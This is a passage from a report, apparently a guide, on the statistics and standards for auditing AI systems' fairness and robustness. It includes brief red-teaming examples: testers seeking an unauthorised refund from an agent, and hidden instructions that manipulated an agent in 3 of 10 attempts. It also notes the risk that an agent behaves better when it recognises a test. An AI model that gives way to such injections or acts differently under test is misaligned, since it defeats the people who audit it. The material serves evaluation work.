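The 3,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 545 independent tests (3,000 ÷ 5.5). Running the same prompts more times would add little, because at this correlation each prompt can count for at most two independent tests, and all 300 for at most 600.

A correlation of 0.5 is at the low end of what researchers have measured. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlations between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two sets of instructions. The correlations were high, between 0.59 and 0.95, because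 the models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts at about 80 per cent of the problems.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in language models' answers, ran each model 6,750 times in total on 225 short scenarios. Because the repeated answers hardly varied, treating every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *GYROval* analysed the results by scenario instead.

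The figure of 545 is an approximation, and it is least reliable when an agent passes every run, because the correlation cannot be estimated from results that do not vary. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula. A cautious practitioner would count the 300 prompts as 300 tests, which supports a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 the company would get by counting runs.

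Different prompts can overlap as well. If a tester writes 120 templates and makes 25 versions of each, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template means the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

Published results often omit what a reader needs to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that went wrong, but not the share of responses, which are what users receive. Kaur also looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents gave the correlation.

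### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the same problem in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in one fixed test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test.

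Ten error-free runs of each of the 300 refund requests are strong evidence that the system is accurate on those requests, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate on new ones. An assurance claim is nearly always about future or unseen cases, so the practitioner needs an estimate of generalized accuracy, which covers similar requests outside the test set, along with its wider uncertainty interval.

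Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs of their programming problems gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and recommend using a generalized linear mixed model. It estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, and often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which the analyst can partly check.

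The technique also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less between questions. For further testing, new questions would therefore be more useful on the first task and repeated runs on the second.

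For most tests like the one Zhou and colleagues ran, adding new questions is more useful than repeating existing ones. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed their intervals by 14 per cent for the typical model and by 23 per cent at most. They still recommend running each question two or three times, because a tester who runs it once cannot estimate the correlation. The models they tested ran at a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

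NIST's publication helps practitioners calculate uncertainty correctly. It sets no sample size or acceptable error rate, and NIST says that no single formula suits every evaluation. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests is also voluntary, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

### Sampling, searching and proving

Random sampling, the method behind the calculations above, is one of four common ways to test robustness.

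| Method | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The failure rate is below a calculated bound in the conditions sampled | Very rare failures and deliberate attacks | Ten times as many tests for a bound ten times lower |
| Adversarial search | Testers with a stated method, access and time found no failure | How often failures occur | Skilled staff or computing time |
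| Formal verification | No input in a defined range breaks a stated property | Every input outside that range | Computing time, which can rise steeply with the size of the network |
| Statistical certification | With stated confidence, no change below a calculated size alters the answer to one input | Other kinds of change, and other inputs | Thousands of runs for each input |

In an adversarial search, people or programs look for inputs that make the system fail, using each response to decide what to try next. This method finds rare faults far more efficiently than random sampling, and Compact recommends it to auditors who cannot inspect a model's workings.

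A search that finds no failures does not establish a failure rate. The 3/n rule requires inputs drawn in proportion to real use, and a searcher deliberately chooses inputs that are not. The attempts are also not independent, because each depends on the last. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who makes 100 such attempts has completed one trial. Putting n = 100 into the formula would give a meaningless bound of 3 per cent.

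A successful search doesn't give a failure rate either. If the expert finds one attachment that makes the agent pay out, ordinary customers may never send anything like it, but an attacker who learns of it can send it every day. How often the agent fails in normal use is therefore the wrong measure for a claim about attacks.

A search that finds no failures can still be good evidence if the practitioner knows how well the search works. Kaur recommends trying it first on a model known to have the fault. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the practitioner thought the agent equally likely to be either, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that it is unsafe from 50 to 10 per cent. If the search also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable agents, the same result lowers it only to 40 per cent. A high success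 rate is therefore not enough to judge a search by, because the method may succeed almost as often against acceptable agents as against unsafe ones.

A claim of robustness can be less impressive than "secure against attack" but easier to audit. A practitioner could check every part of a claim such as "Three testers, each with 40 hours and access to the agent's instructions, found no way to obtain an unauthorised refund, using a method that had exposed 18 of 20 agents with planted faults." For the result to be good evidence, the planted faults must resemble real ones, and the agent must not behave better because it recognises the test.

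Formal verification uses mathematics to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. A developer might prove that a system gives a photograph of a stop sign the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than two brightness levels out of 255. Testing a sample of the possible changes, however large, could not establish this. ISO's (2023) standard on formal methods recognises three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results matter in an audit because a developer might report 9,400 proofs from 10,000 photographs without saying how many of the other 600 were inconclusive and how many had counterexamples.

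Each such proof applies to one photograph and one kind of change. It doesn't cover fog, and the developer still needs a random sample of photographs to estimate how many new ones would have the same protection. For the refund agent, nobody has a mathematical definition of every honest or deceptive request. But the company can cap refunds at £50 in the payment software and prove that the software never exceeds the cap. That proof holds whatever the language model does, so it is often worth moving a critical limit out of the model and into ordinary code.

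Statistical certification uses sampling to give a guarantee about a range of inputs. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, software adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the photograph can alter the majority answer. The calculation starts with the bound for tests with no failures. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 99.7 per cent of all possible noisy copies would get it too. Using 100,000 copies extends the guaranteed distance by less than 50 per cent. The guarantee covers only the majority answer, so it doesn't apply to a car that classifies each photograph once.

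The method should follow from the claim. Sampling suits the claim about ordinary refund requests, and a search suits a claim about attackers. A search that finds no breaches is the wrong kind of evidence for "fewer than 1 breach per 1,000 requests", however long it runs.

### Minimum evidence in the October 2026 study

Owotogbe and colleagues, whose study produced the 44 requirements for robustness audits, advise standards bodies to define the minimum evidence for a robustness claim and set rules on terminology, access, auditors' competence and reassessment. They advise against prescribing a single test, metric or threshold, because these should depend on the system, its use and the risk.

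The study doesn't define that minimum. One requirement is that an audit check whether there are enough data to assess the relevant groups and conditions reliably, and 86 per cent of the practitioners agreed with it. Another is that an auditor who can run only a small test should limit the conclusion to what the test covered. Both are sensible, but an auditor with 400 tests and another with 3,000 could each claim to comply.

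A rule for calculating sample size, like the one suggested for selection rates, would close much of this gap if it also covered how to count repeated runs. A company could still choose its own acceptance level, so the study's good objection to fixed thresholds wouldn't apply.

The practitioners also insisted that having a safeguard is not evidence that it works. Several wanted auditors to test whether a safeguard reduces failures, under which conditions, and what it makes worse. This would rule out the common practice of only confirming that an input filter exists.

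The researchers propose trials in real audits, since their survey measured only agreement. Agreeing was easy because the questionnaire listed 43 desirable things and required no trade-offs between them. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses. Forty per cent of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57 per cent were aged 18 to 24.

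The study may have so little on sample sizes because of how its papers were chosen. To keep the search manageable, the researchers searched the main databases for papers that mentioned both practitioners or similar groups and an interview or survey. They acknowledge that this may have excluded technical work on robustness, which contains most of the statistics.

### What the robustness standards require

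The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Part 1, which ISO (2021) published as a technical report, gives background on existing methods. Part 2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods. Part 3, the draft with the German speech example, covers statistical methods. ISO lists it as still under development, with voting closed.

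Part 3 is the closest of the three to a standard for the evidence in a robustness claim. Under the December 2025 draft, a developer must:

- specify its robustness objectives and how it will measure them
- identify the perturbations, or changes in conditions, that the system should withstand
- define thresholds and justify them in its documentation
- test each part of the system's domain against the threshold for that part
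- test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.

These requirements would improve the road-sign claim. A developer that treated stop signs as a separate part of the domain would need a threshold for them, and could not rely on an overall figure of 95.6 per cent when the figure for stop signs was 70 per cent. The developer would also have to test noise and fog together if cars are likely to encounter both.

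Developers still choose the levels, so one could justify 95 per cent and another 90 for the same kind of classifier. A developer that sets no threshold at the start must set one during development, after considering how well the system performs under normal conditions. This is practical, since developers often cannot know early on what is achievable. It also lets them choose a threshold they already expect the system to meet, so a practitioner should find out when the threshold was chosen and what results the developer had seen by then.

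The phrase "meaningful combinations" is also very open to interpretation. Five perturbations that can each be absent or present at one of three severities produce 1,024 conditions. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each condition, a developer would have to run more than 300,000 tests without a failure. Developers are unlikely to do that, so the strength of the evidence will depend heavily on which combinations they consider meaningful.

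The European robustness standard is at an earlier stage. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figure for that level. A provider that falls short can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to connect the Act's legal terms with those of machine learning research, which is necessary before anyone can turn Article 15 into tests.

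European standards bodies originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2 but have since separated them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now titles Part 2 "Transparency", and StandICT.eu lists accuracy as Part 4. Robustness is now Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below describes a transparency standard, and a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, directs readers to Part 2 for robustness. Providers looking for robustness tests may therefore buy the wrong draft.

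The project began in August, so it can't yet give practitioners an agreed level. The finished standard may not give one either, because the planned standards are horizontal, meaning they cover every sector. *Lost in Vagueness* criticised them for this in 2025 and proposed a standard with several layers that take account of the use, the data and the model. A layer for road-sign classifiers could set a minimum for stop signs in fog, which wouldn't apply to a refund agent. A shared layer could include the rule that ten runs of one prompt don't count as ten tests.

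## How long a conclusion holds when the system changes

Fairness and robustness tests describe a system as it was during the test, but people rely on the results later. Suppose the employer's practitioner examines the period from January to June, reports on 31 August, and does the same the following year. On the day before the second report, the newest evidence a recruitment agency can read is 14 months old. How much of that evidence still holds depends on what has changed since the period it covers.

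### What each kind of change leaves standing

| Change | Signal | Earlier evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates its model | A new version in the release records | Checks on gender labels and other data; results for the old version, as history |
| A supplier replaces the model underneath | Notice under the contract, or different answers to a fixed set of prompts | Tests of the vendor's own programs, such as the one that reads CVs |
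| The users or their data shift | A different mix of inputs or scores | Results for each type of input, if the practitioner kept them separate |
| Tools or instructions change | An edit in the configuration records | Limits in ordinary code, such as a refund cap, if nobody touched that code |
| The system learns in use | Different answers to the same prompts, with no new release | Evidence about limits on what the system can learn, but little about its current behaviour |

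A change in users often invalidates less evidence than a new model does. As in the speech-recognition example, a new mix of users can change the overall failure rate even when the system stays the same. A practitioner can calculate the new overall rate without another test, but only if they recorded a separate rate for each type of input.

A system that learns while in use is harder to deal with because it changes without a new release. The vendor can save a copy of the system's weights and memory each week, so the practitioner at least has fixed versions to test.

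In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends matching each change to the tests it affects and repeating only those tests, if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is cheaper than a full audit, but it can be difficult to show that the rest is unaffected, because one new line in a language model's instructions may alter its answers to unrelated requests.

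### Opinions on a date, over a period and in near-real time

A SOC 2 Type I report gives an opinion on a single date. This suits facts that a practitioner can observe that day, such as which model is installed and who can edit its instructions. One day provides too few applicants to assess selection rates reliably. If 1,500 women and 1,500 men apply to the employer each month, only about 50 of each apply on 30 June.

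An assurance opinion that covers a period draws on more decisions than one that covers a single date. Fini, which sells AI agents for customer service, says a Type II report covers six to twelve months. A longer period narrows the confidence interval, but if it includes several versions of a model, reporting each version separately widens the intervals again.

Continuous auditing, in which auditors report on events as they happen or shortly afterward, would shorten the wait for evidence. The IAASB says its standards "do not contemplate a continuous audit approach". It notes that cloud computing has made the approach more feasible, but for now it plans only to monitor how widely companies and auditors adopt it. It adds that adoption may eventually require revising its standards more extensively than it is now considering.

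A practitioner could partly address this under ISAE 3000 by reporting on a series of short periods, but each report would need its own sufficient evidence. A monthly report on this employer would cover 1,500 applications from each group, and showing that a ratio of 0.83 is above the 0.80 tolerance takes about 9,500 from each.

Some claims are much easier to audit continuously. In the United States, an agent may make sales calls only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone, a limit that Fini gives as an example of a testable number. A program can check every call in the log against this limit. A single call at 10 p.m. breaks the rule, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate a rate.

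### Rules that tie re-examination to change

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined in advance in its technical documentation don't count as substantial. A customer that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's duties, so an employer that retrains a rented model could become responsible for assessing it.

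The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

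AIUC-1 relies more on a regular schedule, with outside tests at least every three months and an audit every year. Vendors must also decide which changes need formal approval and test those changes internally before release. The standard does not require an earlier outside test when a system changes.

An AI agent that examines photographs of moles and books urgent appointments could come under all three sets of rules. Suppose its maker retrains the image model a week after an outside test. In a set of 1,000 photographs of melanomas, the new version detects 920, up from 900. But in the 100 of those photographs that show dark skin, it detects 80, down from 88.

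Suppose the maker's FDA plan permits retraining only if the new version finds at least 90 per cent of melanomas overall and 85 per cent for each skin tone. The update fails the second condition, so the maker can't release it under the plan and has to improve the model or ask the FDA to review the new version. If the plan had set only the overall figure, the update would have passed.

Under the EU AI Act, once the rules for medical devices apply, the answer would depend on the maker's first assessment. If the maker had planned for retraining within the same two limits, this version would fall outside the planned changes. It would probably also affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement, and if it did, the maker would need a new assessment.

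AIUC-1 might not require approval for the update. It lists selecting a model among the changes that need approval, but doesn't mention retraining. It also covers other changes with a material effect, such as a 10 per cent change in evaluation results. Overall detection has risen by about 2 per cent and detection on dark skin has fallen by about 9 per cent, so the maker could argue that the update needs no formal approval. The next outside test is almost three months away. AIUC's submission is stricter than its standard here, because it lists fine-tuning, a form of retraining, among the changes that should prompt a reassessment.

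The FDA's approach handles this update best because the regulator agrees to the tests and pass marks before the maker has any results. A standard for hiring models could use the same approach even though no regulator approves such models in advance. The practitioner would assess the vendor's plan first, then check each update against it.

A percentage trigger also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose the trigger is a 10 per cent change, and four updates each lower an agent's accuracy by 4 percentage points, taking it from 90 per cent to 74 in total. No update reaches the trigger if the vendor compares each version with the one before, but the third does if the vendor compares each version with the one the auditor tested.

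A reassessment trigger that depends on someone changing the system will miss a shift in the people who use it. Someone has to keep measuring to detect that shift.

### Why repeated checks need their own statistics

Suppose the employer tests every month whether its model passes women and men at different rates, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the model passes both groups at the same rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. With weekly tests, it is 93 per cent.

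Adding each month's data to the earlier data reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Because the results overlap, the chance of a false alarm over twelve checks is only about 20 per cent, but it grows with every further check. Someone who checks continuously will eventually reject a true claim, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

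The employer could divide the 5 per cent level by 12 for each test, which keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year below 5 per cent. But it would then need about 75 per cent more applications each month to have the same chance of detecting a real gap, and it must know in advance how many tests it will run. Another method halves the level for each new batch of data, which allows an unlimited number of batches. But by the twelfth batch, the permitted chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 80,000, so only a very large gap would trigger the alarm.

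### Auditing fairness by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor places imaginary bets that the model is unfair:

1. The auditor starts with a total of 1 and pairs each decision about a woman with one about a man.
2. Before seeing the next pair, the auditor chooses a stake, using only the results so far.
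3. The auditor multiplies the total by 1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result), counting a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0.
4. If the total ever reaches 20, the auditor stops and reports that the model is unfair.

With a stake of 0.2, the auditor multiplies the total by 1.2 if the model passes the man and rejects the woman, and by 0.8 if it does the opposite. If both pass or both fail, the total stays the same. After two pairs of the first kind and one of the second, a total that starts at 1 becomes 1 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8, or about 1.15.

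If the model passes women and men at the same rate, gains and losses balance on average however the auditor chooses the stakes. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. This is the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, but it covers the whole series of looks, however long. To bet on unfairness in either direction, the auditor can split the starting total equally between two such games, one of which then has to grow 40-fold to reach the same threshold by itself.

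This freedom can delay an alarm. Suppose the model passes 36 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women. With a stake of 0.2, which is close to the best for this gap, the total reaches 20 after about 330 pairs on average. But some audits take much longer, and an auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of an alarm has to allow for about 830 pairs, compared with about 570 for a single test with its sample size fixed in advance.

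Small gaps take far longer to detect. Chugg and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, the expected number of pairs is at most:

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

Here Δ is the gap between the two rates and α is the permitted risk of a false alarm. Halving the gap raises this limit more than fourfold.

The employer claims that the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is at least 0.80, not that the rates are equal. The auditor can test this by multiplying the man's result in each pair by 0.80 before subtracting the woman's. Suppose 36 per cent of men still pass, the employer receives 50 pairs of applications a day, and the auditor uses the best fixed stake. If the ratio falls to 0.50, the alarm comes after about 170 pairs on average, or less than four days. If it falls only to 0.75, the alarm takes about 6,500 pairs, or more than four months. The method can quickly catch a model that falls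 far below 0.80, but one that narrowly misses it could reject thousands of people before the alarm.

A long period in which the model is fair can add to the delay. An auditor who keeps staking 0.2 on a model that passes 36 per cent of both groups will typically have a twentieth of the starting total left after about 320 pairs. If the model then becomes unfair, the alarm will take roughly twice as long. Chugg and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with a stake of zero and adjusting it to the results so far. They prove that drift doesn't greatly lengthen the expected wait from when the gap opens if the gap stays open, but an alarm isn't guaranteed if it closes.

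Another test used census data and replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit and generally detected the change sooner than the method that halves the significance level for each batch. The halving method sometimes exceeded its limit because its guarantee doesn't hold when the data shift.

The same approach can reveal when a supplier changes its model without notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated suppliers that diverted 30 per cent of requests to a different model. A betting test detected a model of another size from the same family after about 28 queries on average, and a distinct model after about 68. But when only the model's randomness setting differed, the test raised an alarm within 200 queries in fewer than 1 per cent of trials.

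An auditor can also draw cases one at a time from a fixed pool, as in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026). This method can reveal a change in the model, but not a change in who applies. The paper adds that tests using richer outputs, such as scores, are proxies for a test of the model's actual decisions.

An employer with many posts and groups would need many sequential tests at once. Auditors can merge these into one valid test, but *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that there are no known explicit bounds on how long merged tests take to raise an alarm.

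The absence of an alarm doesn't justify a positive opinion, because the total may stay below 20 for lack of data. To support the employer's claim, the auditor has to place the opposite bet, that the ratio is above 0.80, and wait for that bet's total to reach 20.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use a similar pair of bets for adversarial searches, in which the auditor chooses each case in light of earlier results. One bet is that the model performs below a set level on some sizeable group of inputs, and the other is that the auditor's search will not find such a group. If the second bet wins, the model has passed that audit, but this shows that the model is robust in general only if the search would eventually have found any weakness that exists. In some experiments, 20 observations were enough for a conclusion, which helps when experts have to grade each answer by hand.

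### The case that periodic audits cannot keep pace

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that point-in-time audits cannot keep up with AI agents. An agent may run for only seconds, copy itself and use several tools, while the auditor may not read documents about it until long afterwards. Lupo and colleagues want AI assurance to follow cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their controls.

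The TAIP proposal divides a claim into objectives and risks and links each risk to tests that report success or failure. A program calculates the success rates, weights them and combines them into one score for the claim. It compares the score with a threshold that management has set and reports a colour, such as green or red. The program can repeat this on a schedule or whenever a specified event occurs.

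The evidence for TAIP is thin. Lupo and colleagues, who designed it, rated it and 13 existing frameworks on a scale they also devised. Only TAIP reached level 4, which means ready for continuous monitoring, in all three areas of governance, operations and audit. They acknowledge that the scale could favour TAIP.

Their other evidence is a worked example of a fictional firm that gives its staff an AI assistant. In one test, an automated attacker used hidden instructions to manipulate an agent in 3 of 10 attempts. The group of tests that included this one scored 77 per cent, below the required 80. But the data protection tests scored 85 per cent and carried more weight, so the overall score was 81.8 per cent, just above the board's threshold of 80, and the system was rated "Green with Exceptions".

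Lupo and colleagues point out that the failure stays visible and triggers repairs, but a busy director may see a green result and read no further. Ten attempts are also very little evidence, since the results are compatible with a true attack success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. One more successful attack would have pulled the overall score below the threshold. Running the same ten attempts every hour would produce a continuous signal, but it would provide little evidence about other attacks and require statistical methods for repeated checks.

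The argument about speed is convincing for records of what each agent did, because nobody can reconstruct those actions months later without logs. It's a weaker argument against periodic audits in general. Thousands of short-lived agents may share one template, one set of permissions and one spending cap. A practitioner can examine these once, then again when they change.

### When the auditor becomes part of the control

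Continuous auditing can also weaken the auditor's independence. If the auditor's alarm prompts the employer to withdraw a faulty model, the alarm has become one of the employer's controls. The employer may then cut back its own monitoring, and the auditor's next opinion on the controls will partly cover the auditor's own work.

This objection is strongest when the auditor also sets thresholds or helps with repairs. Brackmann's process for continuous ethical audits, which has not yet been evaluated, repeats a cycle from defining the scope to implementing changes. An internal team can sensibly run the whole cycle, but an outside practitioner who did so would be auditing their own repairs. AIUC recommends that the people who review tests and controls be separate from development and day-to-day operations.

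Dividing the work answers most of the objection. The employer runs the monitoring, and the practitioner tests it by recalculating figures from the raw log and planting known faults to see whether the employer notices them. The practitioner can also compare the dates on which each of them detected a problem. If the employer detected a fall in women's pass rate on 3 May and the practitioner detected it on 5 May, the control works without the practitioner. If the employer acted only after the practitioner called, the practitioner should report a weakness in the control, even if the employer has since fixed the model.

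TAIP fits the employer's side of this division. It collects results from the company's own controls, assumes someone else has checked those controls, and uses thresholds set by management. Its score is therefore closer to a claim by management, which a practitioner could audit, than to an independent conclusion.

Even with this division, it is hard to decide when the practitioner should tell the employer about signs of unfairness. Suppose the running total in a betting test has reached 15, which is a strong sign of unfairness but below the alarm threshold of 20. Telling the employer could protect applicants sooner, but it would also let the employer adjust the model just enough to avoid the alarm. The parties can agree before the work begins who will see the running total and when, and the practitioner can state those terms in the report.

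## Whether two assurance reports can be compared

People often read assurance reports to choose between systems. A credit broker deciding which of two lenders to recommend may have a report on each lender's model and want to know which model treats women and men more equally. The broker can tell from the reports only if the practitioners examined similar things in similar ways, or disclosed enough for the broker to allow for the differences.

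### Two reports with the same conclusion

Suppose two lenders, Northgate and Harbour, each publish a short assurance report. Northgate's practitioner writes: "We examined management's statement that the lending model treated women and men fairly in 2025. We tested loan decisions and noted no material exceptions." Harbour's practitioner writes the same about April to June 2026. All other details are in the practitioners' files.

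| | Northgate | Harbour | In the published report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model treated women and men fairly | The same | Yes |
| Boundary | The model's recommendations | Final decisions, after staff review | No |
| Criteria | Women's approval rate at least 0.80 times men's | At least 0.70 times men's | No |
| Tests | Recalculated the ratio | Recalculated the ratio and traced 60 decisions to loan files | No |
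| Sample | 400 women and 400 men | All 12,000 decisions | No |
| Access | A spreadsheet the lender prepared | The decision log itself | No |
| Level of assurance | Limited | Reasonable | No |
| Period | January to December 2025 | April to June 2026 | Yes |

The missing criteria are the biggest obstacle to comparing the reports. Harbour's ratio was 0.76, which meets its own tolerance but would have failed Northgate's. Northgate's model approved 200 of the 400 men and 164 of the 400 women, a ratio of 0.82. The 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.96, which includes Harbour's 0.76, so the broker can't tell which lender's true ratio was higher.

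If the lenders published their numbers of applicants and approvals, the broker could resolve some of these mismatches by applying one tolerance to both lenders and calculating the intervals. But the broker still could not add staff decisions to Northgate's figure, or tell whether Northgate had left awkward cases out of its spreadsheet.

ISAE 3000 would have required both practitioners to identify their criteria, state their level of assurance and summarise their work. It would not have required them to publish the sample size or the ratio.

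### The audit rules for large platforms

The audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are the best available evidence on whether real assurance reports can be compared. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The auditor assesses compliance with the whole Act, including its rules on recommender systems, targeted advertising and content moderation. Since every large platform has largely the same duties, the claims in these reports should be unusually easy to compare.

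The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the method:

1. The platform gives the auditor a description of its controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. For each duty, the auditor assesses the inherent, control and detection risks.
3. The auditor sets criteria based on the platform's benchmarks, chooses a materiality threshold and plans the work.
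4. The auditor tests the platform's controls and analyses other information for signs of non-compliance. Direct tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks them necessary.
5. The auditor concludes on each duty separately: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

Every conclusion requires reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". Auditors must justify their sample sizes in the report. The regulation suggests stating a margin of error as one way to do this, but it sets no minimum sample size.

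Auditors warned that results might not be comparable without benchmarks from platforms or third parties, according to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023). Some large firms wanted to apply existing audit standards. The audit firm Forvis Mazars asked for defined thresholds and a phased introduction of limited and reasonable assurance. The Commission kept the requirement for reasonable assurance from the start and did not define the thresholds.

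The audits also cover different periods. The report from X (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, while the one from Google (2025) on its Play store covers June 2024 to May 2025.

The overall opinion is of little use for ranking platforms, because one negative conclusion makes it negative. A reader who wants to compare platforms has to compare the conclusions on each duty. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion, although only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each, it would have a 95 per cent chance of a negative opinion.

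### Different tests of the same duty

Article 26(2), one of the simplest duties, requires platforms to let users label their posts as commercial and to show the label to others. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared eight first-round audits of this duty by four firms. All eight audits found the platform compliant, but the only procedure they all used was questioning management. Seven audits checked that users could reach the labelling tool, and five checked that the label was visible. Only Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn gave a sample size, which was one video.

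The level of detail also varied between audits by the same firm. EY audited five of the eight platforms. For YouTube, it noticed that the tool worked differently in the mobile app and on the website, but its report on Pinterest left out the label that Pinterest promotes to influencers.

The differences are larger when the duty concerns an algorithm. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four first-round reports on three such duties.

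| Duty | EY on YouTube | EY on Facebook and Instagram | KPMG on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that users could find and change the setting | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are minors with reasonable certainty | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in separating minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age users had stated; the platforms show minors no ads | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
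| Show no ads based on profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

These procedures support different conclusions. EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations is evidence that the setting has an effect, while finding the setting on Facebook is evidence only that it exists. None of the three advertising checks would detect a system that infers a user's health from apparently harmless data.

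A platform also seems to have been judged more harshly because its auditor was candid. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged limits to its assessment, whereas YouTube received positive ones on claims without supporting statistics. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion means that the auditor has reasonable assurance of non-compliance. An auditor who lacks evidence should explain why no conclusion is possible. If firms use "negative" for both situations, readers can't tell whether the platform broke a rule or the auditor lacked the evidence to judge.

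Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But most readers have only the public versions for comparing platforms.

### Benchmarks the platforms choose

The criteria also differ, because platforms supply many of them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where it had any. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for handling certain complaints. If another platform chose a week, both could receive positive conclusions.

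Holznagel argues that this misreads the rules, since auditors must assess compliance with the Act, not with the platform's interpretation of it. The regulation supports the auditors more than Holznagel allows. Under its recitals, an auditor who finds a platform compliant by its own benchmarks, but has remarks on those benchmarks, should conclude "positive with comments". An auditor can therefore give a form of positive conclusion even if they think a benchmark is weak.

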